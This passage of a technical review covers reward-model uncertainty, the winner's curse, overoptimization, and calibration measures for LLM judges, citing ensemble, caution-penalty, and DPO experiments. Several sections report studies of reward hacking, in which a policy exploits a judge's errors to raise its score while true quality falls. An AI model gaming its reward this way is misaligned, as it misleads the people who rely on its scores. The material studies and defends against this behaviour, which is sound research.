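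It is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to that success. Comparing the best and worst of all 30 responses, without uncertainty estimates, worked nearly as well, though the LLM judge had to score every response instead of two. The experiment did not test a rule that paired the responses with the highest and lowest estimated scores, so the results show that pairs with large score gaps are good for DPO training, but not that uncertainty estimates help to find them. DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection also varied between tests. It was 0.20 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.08 on a test of truthfulness and only 0.016 on school mathematics, and DeltaUCB did no better than random selection on following precise instructions.

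*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from active selection. The experiments used online DPO with policies of up to 7 billion parameters, on tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Labels came from reward models or from GPT-5 models. Win rates were about the same with active and random selection, or slightly better with random. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection.

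This is weak evidence against choosing by ignorance, because the rule didn't measure ignorance. The rule first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest margin in the reward implied by the policy. A policy can have high entropy because a prompt, such as a request for a poem, allows many good answers. Every margin is also zero until training begins to change the policy. The experiment is still a fair test of what a developer might try. Like DeltaUCB, the rule selected for large gaps, but it was less successful. One likely reason is that responses from a single policy differ much less in quality than responses from 30 models.

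Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points on standard benchmarks when it trained on randomly chosen pairs labelled by a weak reward model, but less than half a point with active selection. The difference arose because some of the random runs collapsed, and Oh and colleagues found much smaller gaps with the stronger base models.

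### Separating the question from the lesson

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used almost the same kind of rule as InfoMax. For every prompt, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy wrote sixteen responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks with prior functions predicted the preference for every pair of responses, and the team sent the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions to be labelled. They updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained conventionally on 200,000, with all the labels collected first and the reward model kept fixed while the policy trained.

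Only part of that tenfold saving came from uncertainty. Updating the models continuously with randomly chosen pairs already did much better than the conventional method, and a small change to the policy's update rule kept training from collapsing. Choosing pairs by variance improved results further. The paper's headline projection, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, extends fitted curves well beyond the data.

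The important difference from DPO is that the labels trained a reward model, and most of the policy's training pairs were then made by matching the responses it scored highest with those it scored lowest. In the version with random queries, whose training procedure the active version largely shares, only a quarter of the policy's training pairs had been sent for labelling. The labels could therefore be used to reduce the reward model's uncertainty while the policy still learned from pairs with clearly different scores. This fits the results from *ActiveUltraFeedback*, although no experiment has yet compared the two arrangements with everything else held equal.

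The labels in this study came from a simulator, a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final policies. A policy that had learned the simulator's quirks would therefore look as good as one that had learned what people want. The other recent experiments on preferences also relied mainly on reward models, LLM judges or known reward functions for their labels. These sources can label any comparison, but people may struggle with odd ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the most informative comparison can be unnatural, such as a very bad attempt at a task against an irrelevant one. When Zhou and Biyik tried labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted them well, which they attributed to the workers' differing preferences.

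Labels chosen for training are also a poor sample for estimating error rates or setting thresholds. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of all pairs but on 30% of those that a selection rule picks. Estimating its error rate from the picked pairs would give 30%, and a deferral threshold fitted to them would send far too many cases for review. The team with 5,000 labels would do well to use some of them on randomly drawn pairs and keep those out of training. It could then use the random pairs to set its thresholds and to check whether a judge trained on selected pairs is better than one trained on the same number of random ones.

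## Optimizing cautiously against an uncertain judge

A judge's mistakes do more damage when a system searches for high scores, because the search finds the responses the judge overrates. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good responses, and a judge scores each one with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest one exceeds that response's true value by an average of 1.77. With four responses, the average excess is 1.03. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse.

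Responses usually do differ in quality. If their true quality has a standard deviation of $s$ and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of $e$, the winner's score is too high by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_n$$

where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. This follows from a formula in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. With 16 responses and $s = e = 1$, the excess is 1.25, and the winner really is 1.25 better than the average response. With $s = 3$, the excess falls to 0.56. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that compete on accumulated scores: real differences in quality can only reduce the bias.

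Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of problems. With 16 problems, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those problems than on new ones. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They describe the corresponding problem in training from human feedback as overoptimization, in which a reward model's score rises while true quality falls. A larger set of problems helps less there, because a reward model that overrates a response gives it the same score every time.

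A response with an inflated score can still be the right choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, points out that the loss from choosing wrongly depends only on which option someone selects, not on its estimated value. If the judge is equally uncertain about all 16 responses, the one with the highest score is still the best bet, and deducting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. In reinforcement learning, an equal deduction for every response to a prompt cancels out, just as the free constant does.

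Unequal uncertainty can change which response is the best choice. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 for eight of the responses and 1.0 for the other eight, and the second group is worse by 0.5. One of the worse responses will have the highest score about 85% of the time. An optimizer therefore needs estimates of how uncertainty differs between the candidates it compares.

### Subtracting a penalty

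The usual remedy is to rank responses by a lower confidence bound, which is the score $r$ minus a multiple $\beta$ of its uncertainty $u$:

$$r_{\text{low}} = r - \beta u$$

Suppose response A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.0, and response B scores 1.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the bounds are 1.0 and 1.5, so the system picks B. Now suppose the uncertainty comes from an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake about A. Because they agree, the estimated uncertainty for A is also 0.2. The bounds become 1.8 and 1.5, and the system picks A.

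The table shows how large $\beta$ must be before the system picks B.

| Reported uncertainty of A | Reported uncertainty of B | System picks B when $\beta$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | No value works |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | No value works |

In the second row, both uncertainties are half their proper size, and doubling $\beta$ makes up for it. A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the one that gives the best responses on a labelled sample will correct the error without measuring it. The absolute scale of the uncertainties therefore doesn't matter when someone tunes the penalty.

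Tuning the penalty weight can't correct uncertainty estimates whose relative sizes are wrong. In the last two rows, the penalty on A is no larger than the penalty on B, so increasing the weight never leads to B. In the third row, the estimates are in the right order, and a weight above 3 would lead to B, but that weight would make the system far too cautious on prompts where the uncertainties have their proper size. The estimates need to be in the right proportions across all the responses that share a weight.

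The free constant in reward models can distort those proportions. Suppose A and B have true uncertainties of 1.0 and 0.2, and the ensemble's constants add an independent variance of 4 to every raw score. The standard deviations become 2.24 and 2.01, so $\beta$ must exceed 1.33 instead of 0.375. Penalizing the variance avoids this problem because the constants add 4 to both variances, which leaves their difference unchanged.

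### What a guarantee needs

A lower confidence bound offers more than a rule of thumb if its intervals have coverage, meaning that they contain the true values. Write $r^*$ for true quality, $\hat{y}$ for the response with the highest lower bound and $y^*$ for the candidate that is truly best. If every candidate's true quality lies within $\beta u$ of its score, then

$$r^*(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; r(\hat{y}) - \beta u(\hat{y}) \;\ge\; r(y^*) - \beta u(y^*) \;\ge\; r^*(y^*) - 2\beta u(y^*)$$

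The first step uses coverage of the chosen response, the middle step holds because $\hat{y}$ has the highest lower bound, and the last step uses coverage of the best response. The system therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best candidate. If B is truly best and $\beta = 1$, the loss is at most 0.4. A very uncertain score for some other response does no harm, because the wide interval keeps that response from being chosen.

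This argument requires the intervals to be reliable for the responses the optimizer selects, which a test on randomly chosen responses doesn't establish. Suppose the intervals contain the true quality for 95% of random responses, and half of the misses are overestimates. Any one response then has a 2.5% chance of a lower bound above its true quality. Among 100 candidates with independent errors, there is a 92% chance that at least one has such a bound, which makes the optimizer more likely to select it than its quality warrants. If the errors are normal, a developer could reduce this chance to 5% by widening the intervals from 1.96 to 3.29 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

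Wider intervals don't help if the judge is badly wrong in a region that the test hardly covers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple hypothetical example of a treatment whose strength can be anything from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in proportion to the strength, reaches 1 at a strength of 0.99, then drops steeply to 0 at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data from randomly chosen strengths. The line's mean squared error is only 0.003, and an interval of plus or minus 0.1 contains the true outcome for 99.1% of strengths. But the line's highest prediction, 0.995, is at full strength, where the true outcome is 0.

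An ensemble would not reveal the mistake. Refitting the line to fresh data gives the same line, so the members would all make the same predictions, and a penalty on their disagreement would be zero everywhere. In a second example, Bastani and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when the model is flexible enough to represent the truth, because the usual safeguards against overfitting bias its predictions where data are sparse.

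They also simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, and built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which learns a model from past placements and uses it to evaluate the new assignments, produced estimated gains of about 60%. Published studies of the real problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Using an accurate, stable or calibrated model did not prevent such errors, and neither did using separate data for the evaluation. The simulated models were not language-model judges, but reward models face the same change in data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on the training responses do not guarantee good behaviour on the responses that the optimized policy produces.

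### When the absolute scale matters

Tuning the penalty requires labels and repeated runs. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty that needs no tuning. The standard training objective already uses a coefficient $\lambda$ to discourage moving the policy away from its starting point. They suppose that the judge provides a distribution $p$ of plausible scores for a response, and ask which single number should replace the score in that objective.

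Their answer imagines an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but must pay for the change at the same price $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{r} = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}$$

To solve this, define $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\lambda}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\lambda}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low scores. Substituting these gives

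$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \lambda \log Z$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$. What remains is the effective reward:

$$\tilde{r} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation equals $e^{-\mu/\lambda + \sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)}$, and the effective reward becomes

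$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and correct uncertainties, response A scores $2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and response B scores $1.7 - 0.02 = 1.68$, so B wins. If the judge reports half the correct standard deviation for both, each penalty falls by three quarters, so A scores 1.875, B scores 1.695, and A wins. The absolute scale of the uncertainty matters because nobody tunes a weight that could compensate for the error.

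The effective reward approaches the ensemble's mean score as $\lambda$ grows and its lowest score as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, so the formula includes two common ways of combining scores as limiting cases. Between these limits, the normal approximation can make the reward far too low. In the earlier medicine example, three models gave margins of 6, −1 and −1 in favour of the short warning. With $\lambda = 1$, the exact formula gives an effective margin of −0.6, while the normal version gives −6.8, although no model's margin was below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a typical error of 71% with five members, and that error carries directly into the reward.

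The derivation doesn't prove that the best weight on the variance is $1/(2\lambda)$. The penalties on the policy and the adversary serve different purposes, and the paper sets them equal "for simplicity". A developer who sets the adversary's penalty separately can again tune the weight freely, and can use it to compensate for an overall error in scale. The paper suggests that tuned weights in earlier experiments may have done this.

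Uncertainty alone does not imply caution. A second derivation in the paper has no adversary and treats high reward as evidence that a response is optimal. It gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, which would favour A even more strongly. The penalty comes from assuming that the judge's errors will work against the optimizer, and the winner's curse is a good reason to assume this. The paper reports no experiments, so it is still unclear whether the untuned penalty works in training.

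### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of cautious optimization for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the small models' scores, combined in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

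The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, or about 75% with flipped labels. Optimizing the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

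These results are encouraging, but the setup favoured ensembles. The larger reward model both supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the labels had no consistent bias relative to the test. Human raters may have a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn it.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helps much less when the models share errors. Suppose each of five models has errors with a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8. Averaging reduces the error variance only to 0.84. If 16 responses are equally good, the top-scoring one is then overrated by 1.62 on average, compared with 1.77 for a single model and 0.79 for five models with independent errors. The ensemble's spread also understates the uncertainty, because its variance of about 0.2 implies a standard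 deviation of 0.45, while the averaged score's error has a standard deviation of 0.92. If the correlation were the same for every response, doubling the weight on the uncertainty penalty would correct this. But the models probably share more of their errors on some responses than on others, and then no single weight is right for all of them.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the judge's errors, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but did not eliminate it because the ensemble members shared some errors. Hahami and colleagues note that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

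### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Several reward models can agree on a mistake, so one alternative is to check whether a response resembles those the judge usually handles. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this with a single reward model in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They call the method caution because it reverses curiosity, an older technique that rewards a learning system for finding situations it can't predict.

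1. Sample ordinary responses from the policy on a set of prompts. No labels are necessary.
2. Record the reward model's internal activations at a chosen layer for each response.
3. Train a small second network to predict those activations from the text.
4. For a new response, use the squared prediction error as the uncertainty, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward model's score.

The second network was trained only on ordinary responses, so it should predict badly on unusual ones. The paper proves that subtracting its prediction error improves on plain best-of-n, but only in a simplified linear setting and under strong assumptions.

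The experiments used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 as the policy, with up to 512 responses sampled per prompt. The second network was trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math, and BIG-Bench Hard varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at the best number of samples and at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
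|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Plain best-of-n clearly overoptimizes on all three sets, and the penalty reduces the overoptimization on each. On GSM8K, the penalty adds almost ten points of accuracy at 512 samples. That accuracy is not very sensitive to the penalty's weight, staying between 80% and 81% when the penalty makes up 60% to 80% of the combined score.

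In the bottom row, ignoring the judge's score gave better results on the two unfamiliar sets. This is harder to explain if the penalty estimates the judge's error, because such an estimate should make the score more useful. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's misleading preferences on those problems. The penalty may also measure quality directly, because ordinary responses tend to follow the required format and incorrect ones may not. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long, wrong solution without the required answer line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. The same penalty could reject good answers when a user asks for something unusual.

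The versions of the second network that predicted the activations most accurately gave slightly worse selections, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual responses well. A developer therefore can't choose the predictor by its average prediction error, since it needs to predict poorly on unusual responses. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network made the penalty much weaker, with at most 74.9% accuracy at 512 samples.

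### Caution in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no score to subtract a penalty from, but it can still overoptimize. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found that a DPO policy's win rate against its starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell. The version with the lowest validation loss was not the best one.

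The PEPO method splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each. It then generates each response with a probability roughly proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it. In DPO, a policy's probabilities imply a reward, so this is close to taking the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution is slow when the policies disagree, so the main experiments combined the policies one token at a time.

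On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the best version of PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model. Two earlier cautious variants of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three policies were enough to stop the decline in later epochs. Using more policies made results worse for the two 7-billion-parameter models, since each policy then trained on less data.

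Barla and colleagues also prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a good policy's responses, rather than every possible response. If a good policy always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, its coverage coefficient is $1/0.1 = 10$. A guarantee for ordinary DPO must allow for the worst-covered policy, and if that policy always gives a response that makes up 0.01% of the data, the coefficient is 10,000. The error bounds grow with the square root of the coefficient divided by the number of comparisons, so ordinary DPO would need 1,000 times as many comparisons to get the same bound. As with the lower confidence bound, being uncertain about bad responses does no harm if the method avoids them.

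The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, and it requires more policies than the experiments used. Even with one prompt, ten possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 27. Splitting the data also doesn't remove errors that come from the shared starting model or from a bias in all the labels. The win rates are good evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't explain why two or three policies are enough.

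### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often make a policy cautious by increasing the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that doing this early in training can make reward hacking worse later. They trained Qwen3-14B using DPO with penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version further by reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked its accuracy.

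The measure of damage divides accuracy and the reward models' score by their starting values, then adds up the gap over training whenever the score is higher. The total was 31.1 for the weakest constraint, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. The most constrained policy's responses were nevertheless the closest to the reward models' training data. If this held generally, it would be a reason not to use distance from the training data as the only sign of uncertainty.

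The experiment is weak evidence for that, or for the paradox itself. It has one run per setting and no error bars, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of the training, so the score was usually behind accuracy. With the weakest constraint, the gap fell as low as −3 million, so one of the starting values was probably close to zero. The versions that started with a stronger constraint also had a stronger one in later training, so the effect can't be attributed to the early stage.

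Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a strong constraint makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to make real improvements. But the three policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), and the paper's own proof shows that entropy rises with the strength of the constraint. The paper still supports a reasonable warning that a policy can stay close to its starting point and produce responses that the judge scores badly. The experiment didn't test an uncertainty penalty, so it gives no reason to avoid one.

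### Whether uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that a system can't escape this problem just by giving probabilities to many possible objectives and maximizing their average. A weighted average of slightly wrong objectives is also slightly wrong, so if optimizing a slightly wrong objective hard is dangerous, optimizing the average hard is dangerous too.

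Suppose a system considers ten objectives equally likely. An ordinary plan scores 0.8 on all of them. An unusual plan scores 1.0 on nine and −0.5 on the tenth, for an average of 0.85. The system picks the unusual plan because its average is higher. If the tenth objective is the right one, the system has picked the worse plan, even though it considered that objective and gave it the same weight as each of the others.

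Demski distinguishes several ways the law operates. One is the winner's curse, which calibration helps with because a learner that keeps seeing its high estimates turn out too high will lower them. Bayesian updating guarantees this correction only under assumptions such as the truth being among the learner's hypotheses. Another way is that hard optimization reaches extreme cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Calibration gives little protection there, because a learner can't correct estimates of a kind it has rarely checked. *AISC team report* (2023), a later post from an AI safety research programme, adds that the best-looking actions are usually unlike those in the data, so a system has to rely on its prior beliefs where it optimizes most.

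One commenter asked why overestimates matter if the option with the highest score is still the best. Demski agreed that an error changes no decision if it preserves the order and occurs only at the final step. But correcting the estimates may change the order. If estimates above 0.99 have an average true value of 0.5, a calibrated learner will lower them, and an option at 0.989 will move into first place. Errors at earlier steps can also matter, such as when a system decides how much to give up to keep a group of overrated options available. Demski concluded that without a guarantee of calibration, another argument is needed for why representing uncertainty helps.

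The same commenter had offered such an argument. A system that can detect gaps in its knowledge would see that its hypotheses disagree about an unfamiliar plan and ask a person before acting. Demski replied that this differs from calibration, in which a learner corrects predictable overconfidence or underconfidence. The commenter's system instead makes no claim when it has too little evidence. Asking also has diminishing returns. At some point the remaining hypotheses may differ in ways that no practical question can settle, and the system will then optimize their average.

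The commenter also suggested that the true objective need not be among the hypotheses, as long as some hypothesis vetoes every plan that the true one would veto. Maximizing an average can override a veto, as the ten objectives show, but the cautious rules for ensembles come closer to respecting it. Taking the lowest score gives the ordinary plan 0.8 and the unusual one −0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average gives them 0.8 and 0.4. Both rules pick the ordinary plan, but both fail if no hypothesis vetoes the unusual one, as when all members of an ensemble overrate the same response.

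Demski suggested limiting how hard the system optimizes. A quantilizer does this by ranking ordinary candidates by score and picking at random from the top few percent. In the earlier best-of-n example, 1% of a model's responses exploited a flaw in the judge, and choosing the best of 100 picked an exploit 63% of the time. Picking at random from the top tenth of all the model's possible responses would pick one 10% of the time. This limit doesn't depend on any uncertainty estimate, but the system gives up some of the possible improvement when the judge is right.

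## What the usual calibration measures capture

A judge with a large calibration error can still lead people to the right decisions. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which half of the predictions are 0.4 and half are 0.6. The outcome occurs in 20% of the cases predicted at 0.4 and in 80% of those predicted at 0.6, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Someone who acts whenever the prediction is at least 0.5 would make the same decisions if the predictions were corrected to 0.2 and 0.8.

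The same error leads to worse decisions at other thresholds. Suppose the predictions are a judge's probabilities that a response is harmful. If blocking a harmless response causes a loss of 3 and releasing a harmful one causes a loss of 7, a developer should block when the probability exceeds $3/(3+7) = 0.3$. Both predictions exceed 0.3, so the developer blocks everything. For the responses rated 0.4, the average loss from blocking is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, whereas releasing them would have caused an average loss of $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$. Blocking them therefore adds an average loss of 1.0 per response, or 0.5 averaged over all responses. The error causes similar losses at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8.

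### Decision loss

Hu and Wu turn this into a general measure. Write $U(a,y)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and $a^*(p)$ for the action that would be best if $p$ were the true probability. Let $\hat{p}$ be the observed frequency among cases with prediction $p$. The decision loss for one task is the payoff that a user would gain if someone corrected the predictions:

$$\text{loss}_U = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a^*(\hat{p}),\,y) - U(a^*(p),\,y)\big]$$

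The worst-case version, which they call the calibration decision loss (CDL), is the largest value over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1:

$$\text{CDL} = \sup_{U \in [0,1]} \text{loss}_U$$

The limit on payoffs sets a common scale, since doubling every payoff would double the loss. In the blocking example the penalties range from 0 to 7, so rescaling them to fit the limit reduces the loss from 0.5 to about 0.07.

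When there are two actions and a threshold $t$, a case adds to the loss only if $t$ lies between $p$ and $\hat{p}$, and the amount it adds is proportional to $|\hat{p} - t|$. This is why the error added no loss at 0.5.

The loss can be larger in tasks with more actions. Suppose a judge always gives a probability of 0.4 or 0.6 that response A is better than response B. A system can pick A, pick B or ask a reviewer who is always right. A correct pick earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a review earns slightly more than 0.6 after its cost. The judge is never more than 60% confident, so the system asks for a review every time and earns just over 0.6. Picking the response the judge favors would have been right 80% of the time, so the system loses almost 0.2 per pair. Hu and Wu's results imply that, for this judge, the loss can't exceed 0.2 in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1.

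They prove that the two measures limit each other:

$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

The upper bound covers every task, so a low ECE has some value. In the earlier deferral example, an uncaught error cost 20, a review cost 1 and the ECE was 0.012. The bound limits the average loss to $2 \times 0.012 \times 20 = 0.48$ per verdict, or 480 per 1,000 verdicts. The company actually lost 200. The lower bound shows only that some task has a loss of at least $\text{ECE}^2$, and that may not be a task anyone faces.

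Within these bounds, two judges with the same ECE can have very different CDLs. A judge that always states 0.99 for something that always happens has an ECE of 0.01 and a CDL of at least 0.01. A judge that uses 100 evenly spaced predictions, each too high by 0.01, also has an ECE of 0.01, but its CDL is at most 0.0008, because any given threshold falls between the prediction and the frequency in very few cases.

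The upper bound stops being useful when bad outcomes are rare. If one output in 10,000 is bad, the monitor that gives every output a probability of 0 has an ECE of 0.0001. The bound then allows an average loss of $0.0002L$, where $L$ is the harm from one missed output. That is twice the average loss from missing every bad output, $0.0001L$.

Decision loss also doesn't measure how informative a judge is, because it compares the judge's predictions only with a corrected version of the same predictions. Judge B, which always answers 0.5 on balanced data, has a decision loss of zero in every task. The Brier score has separate terms for calibration and informativeness. Hu and Wu show that its calibration term is the decision loss for one task, with payoff $1-(p-y)^2$. They also prove that ECE is not the decision loss of any single task.

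### Estimating decision loss from a sample

ECE can change a lot when the predictions change slightly, so researchers have proposed smoother measures. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example of a problem that such measures miss. A forecaster states a 50.01% chance of rain on every day that stays dry and 49.99% on every day that turns out wet. These forecasts are almost identical to a constant 50%, which would be calibrated, so the smooth calibration error is only about 0.01%. But someone who carries an umbrella when the stated chance is at least 50% carries it on every dry day and on none of the wet ones. The ECE reflects this problem, at about 50%.

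Rounding both forecasts to 50% would remove the false signal. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that if forecasts are at distance $\varepsilon$ from calibrated ones, adding suitable random noise reduces both ECE and CDL to the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They also prove that no correction applied to the forecasts one at a time can guarantee a better rate.

CDL can be hard to estimate from a sample. If a judge gives every case a slightly different probability, each probability has only one outcome, so its observed frequency is always 0 or 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecaster's true CDL is zero, but the CDL computed from a sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample. The paper proves that any measure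 that limits the loss of everyone who acts on the exact predictions must have this problem.

Their solution is to have people act on rounded predictions. The new measure, SCDL (soft-binned calibration decision loss), works as follows:

1. Round each prediction at random to a neighbouring multiple of $1/m$, with chances that preserve its average. When $m = 4$, a prediction of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2.
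2. Estimate the decision loss of the rounded predictions, ignoring errors small enough for the rounding to have caused them.
3. Repeat this for $m = 2, 4, 8$ and so on. For each $m$, take the larger of the estimated loss and $1/m$. The smallest of these values is the SCDL.

Anyone who rounds predictions in this way before acting on them loses at most four times the SCDL, in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. Estimates of SCDL also converge faster than estimates of binned ECE. Halving the estimation error takes about eight times as many cases for binned ECE and about four times as many for SCDL, apart from a logarithmic factor.

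The experiments used synthetic data and are less decisive than the theory. SCDL had the smallest standard deviation of four measures on three of four data distributions, partly because its values were smaller. Another experiment varied the data 200 times and compared each measure with the decision loss at a threshold of 0.35. For an ordinary logistic regression, both ECE and SCDL correlated strongly with the loss. When the regression's predictions were reversed, ECE still correlated strongly but SCDL only moderately. The test put SCDL at a disadvantage because the decisions used unrounded predictions. Still, it gives no reason to think binned ECE is a poor guide to decision loss.

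A team that knows how much it loses from each outcome has an easier task. It can fit a rescaling on half of its labelled sample, then use the other half to compare the losses from acting on the original and rescaled numbers. The difference is an estimate of the decision loss at the threshold the team uses.

### The measures in *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* is the most systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, and it uses three measures other than accuracy. The first is expected calibration error (ECE), computed after entering each comparison in both orders, so that the first response wins in exactly half of the entries. A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 therefore has an ECE of zero on any test set.

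The second measure checks the bounds around each probability. The upper bound on the probability that A beats B uses the top of A's interval $r \pm \beta u$ and the bottom of B's. After sorting these upper bounds into bins, the researchers compute

$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average upper bound in } B_m,\; 0\big)$$

which they call the expected bound calibration error. Lower bounds give the same value, because an upper bound for A against B is one minus a lower bound for B against A.

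This error increases when bounds are too narrow but not when they are too wide, so a model that always reports bounds of 0 and 1 has an EBCE of zero. Ordinary settings can produce bounds nearly this wide. If two responses have scores 0.5 apart, each with an uncertainty of 1, then $\beta = 2$ gives bounds of 0.03 and 0.99.

Averaging within bins can also hide bounds that are too narrow. For example, a bin might hold 100 pairs, each with an upper bound of 0.9 on the probability that people prefer the first response. People would always prefer it in half of the pairs and would prefer it 70% of the time in the rest. The observed frequency is 0.85, which is below the bound, so the error is zero even though the bound is too low for half of the pairs.

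The third measure, a ranking score, prevents such uninformative models from winning. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Let $w$ be the model's accuracy, $C_T$ the share of all pairs on which it is confident and right, and $C_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The score is

$$\text{RS} = \frac{C_T}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w) + \alpha w}$$

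with $\alpha = 0.2$ in the experiments. A model with endlessly wide bounds is never confident, so it scores zero.

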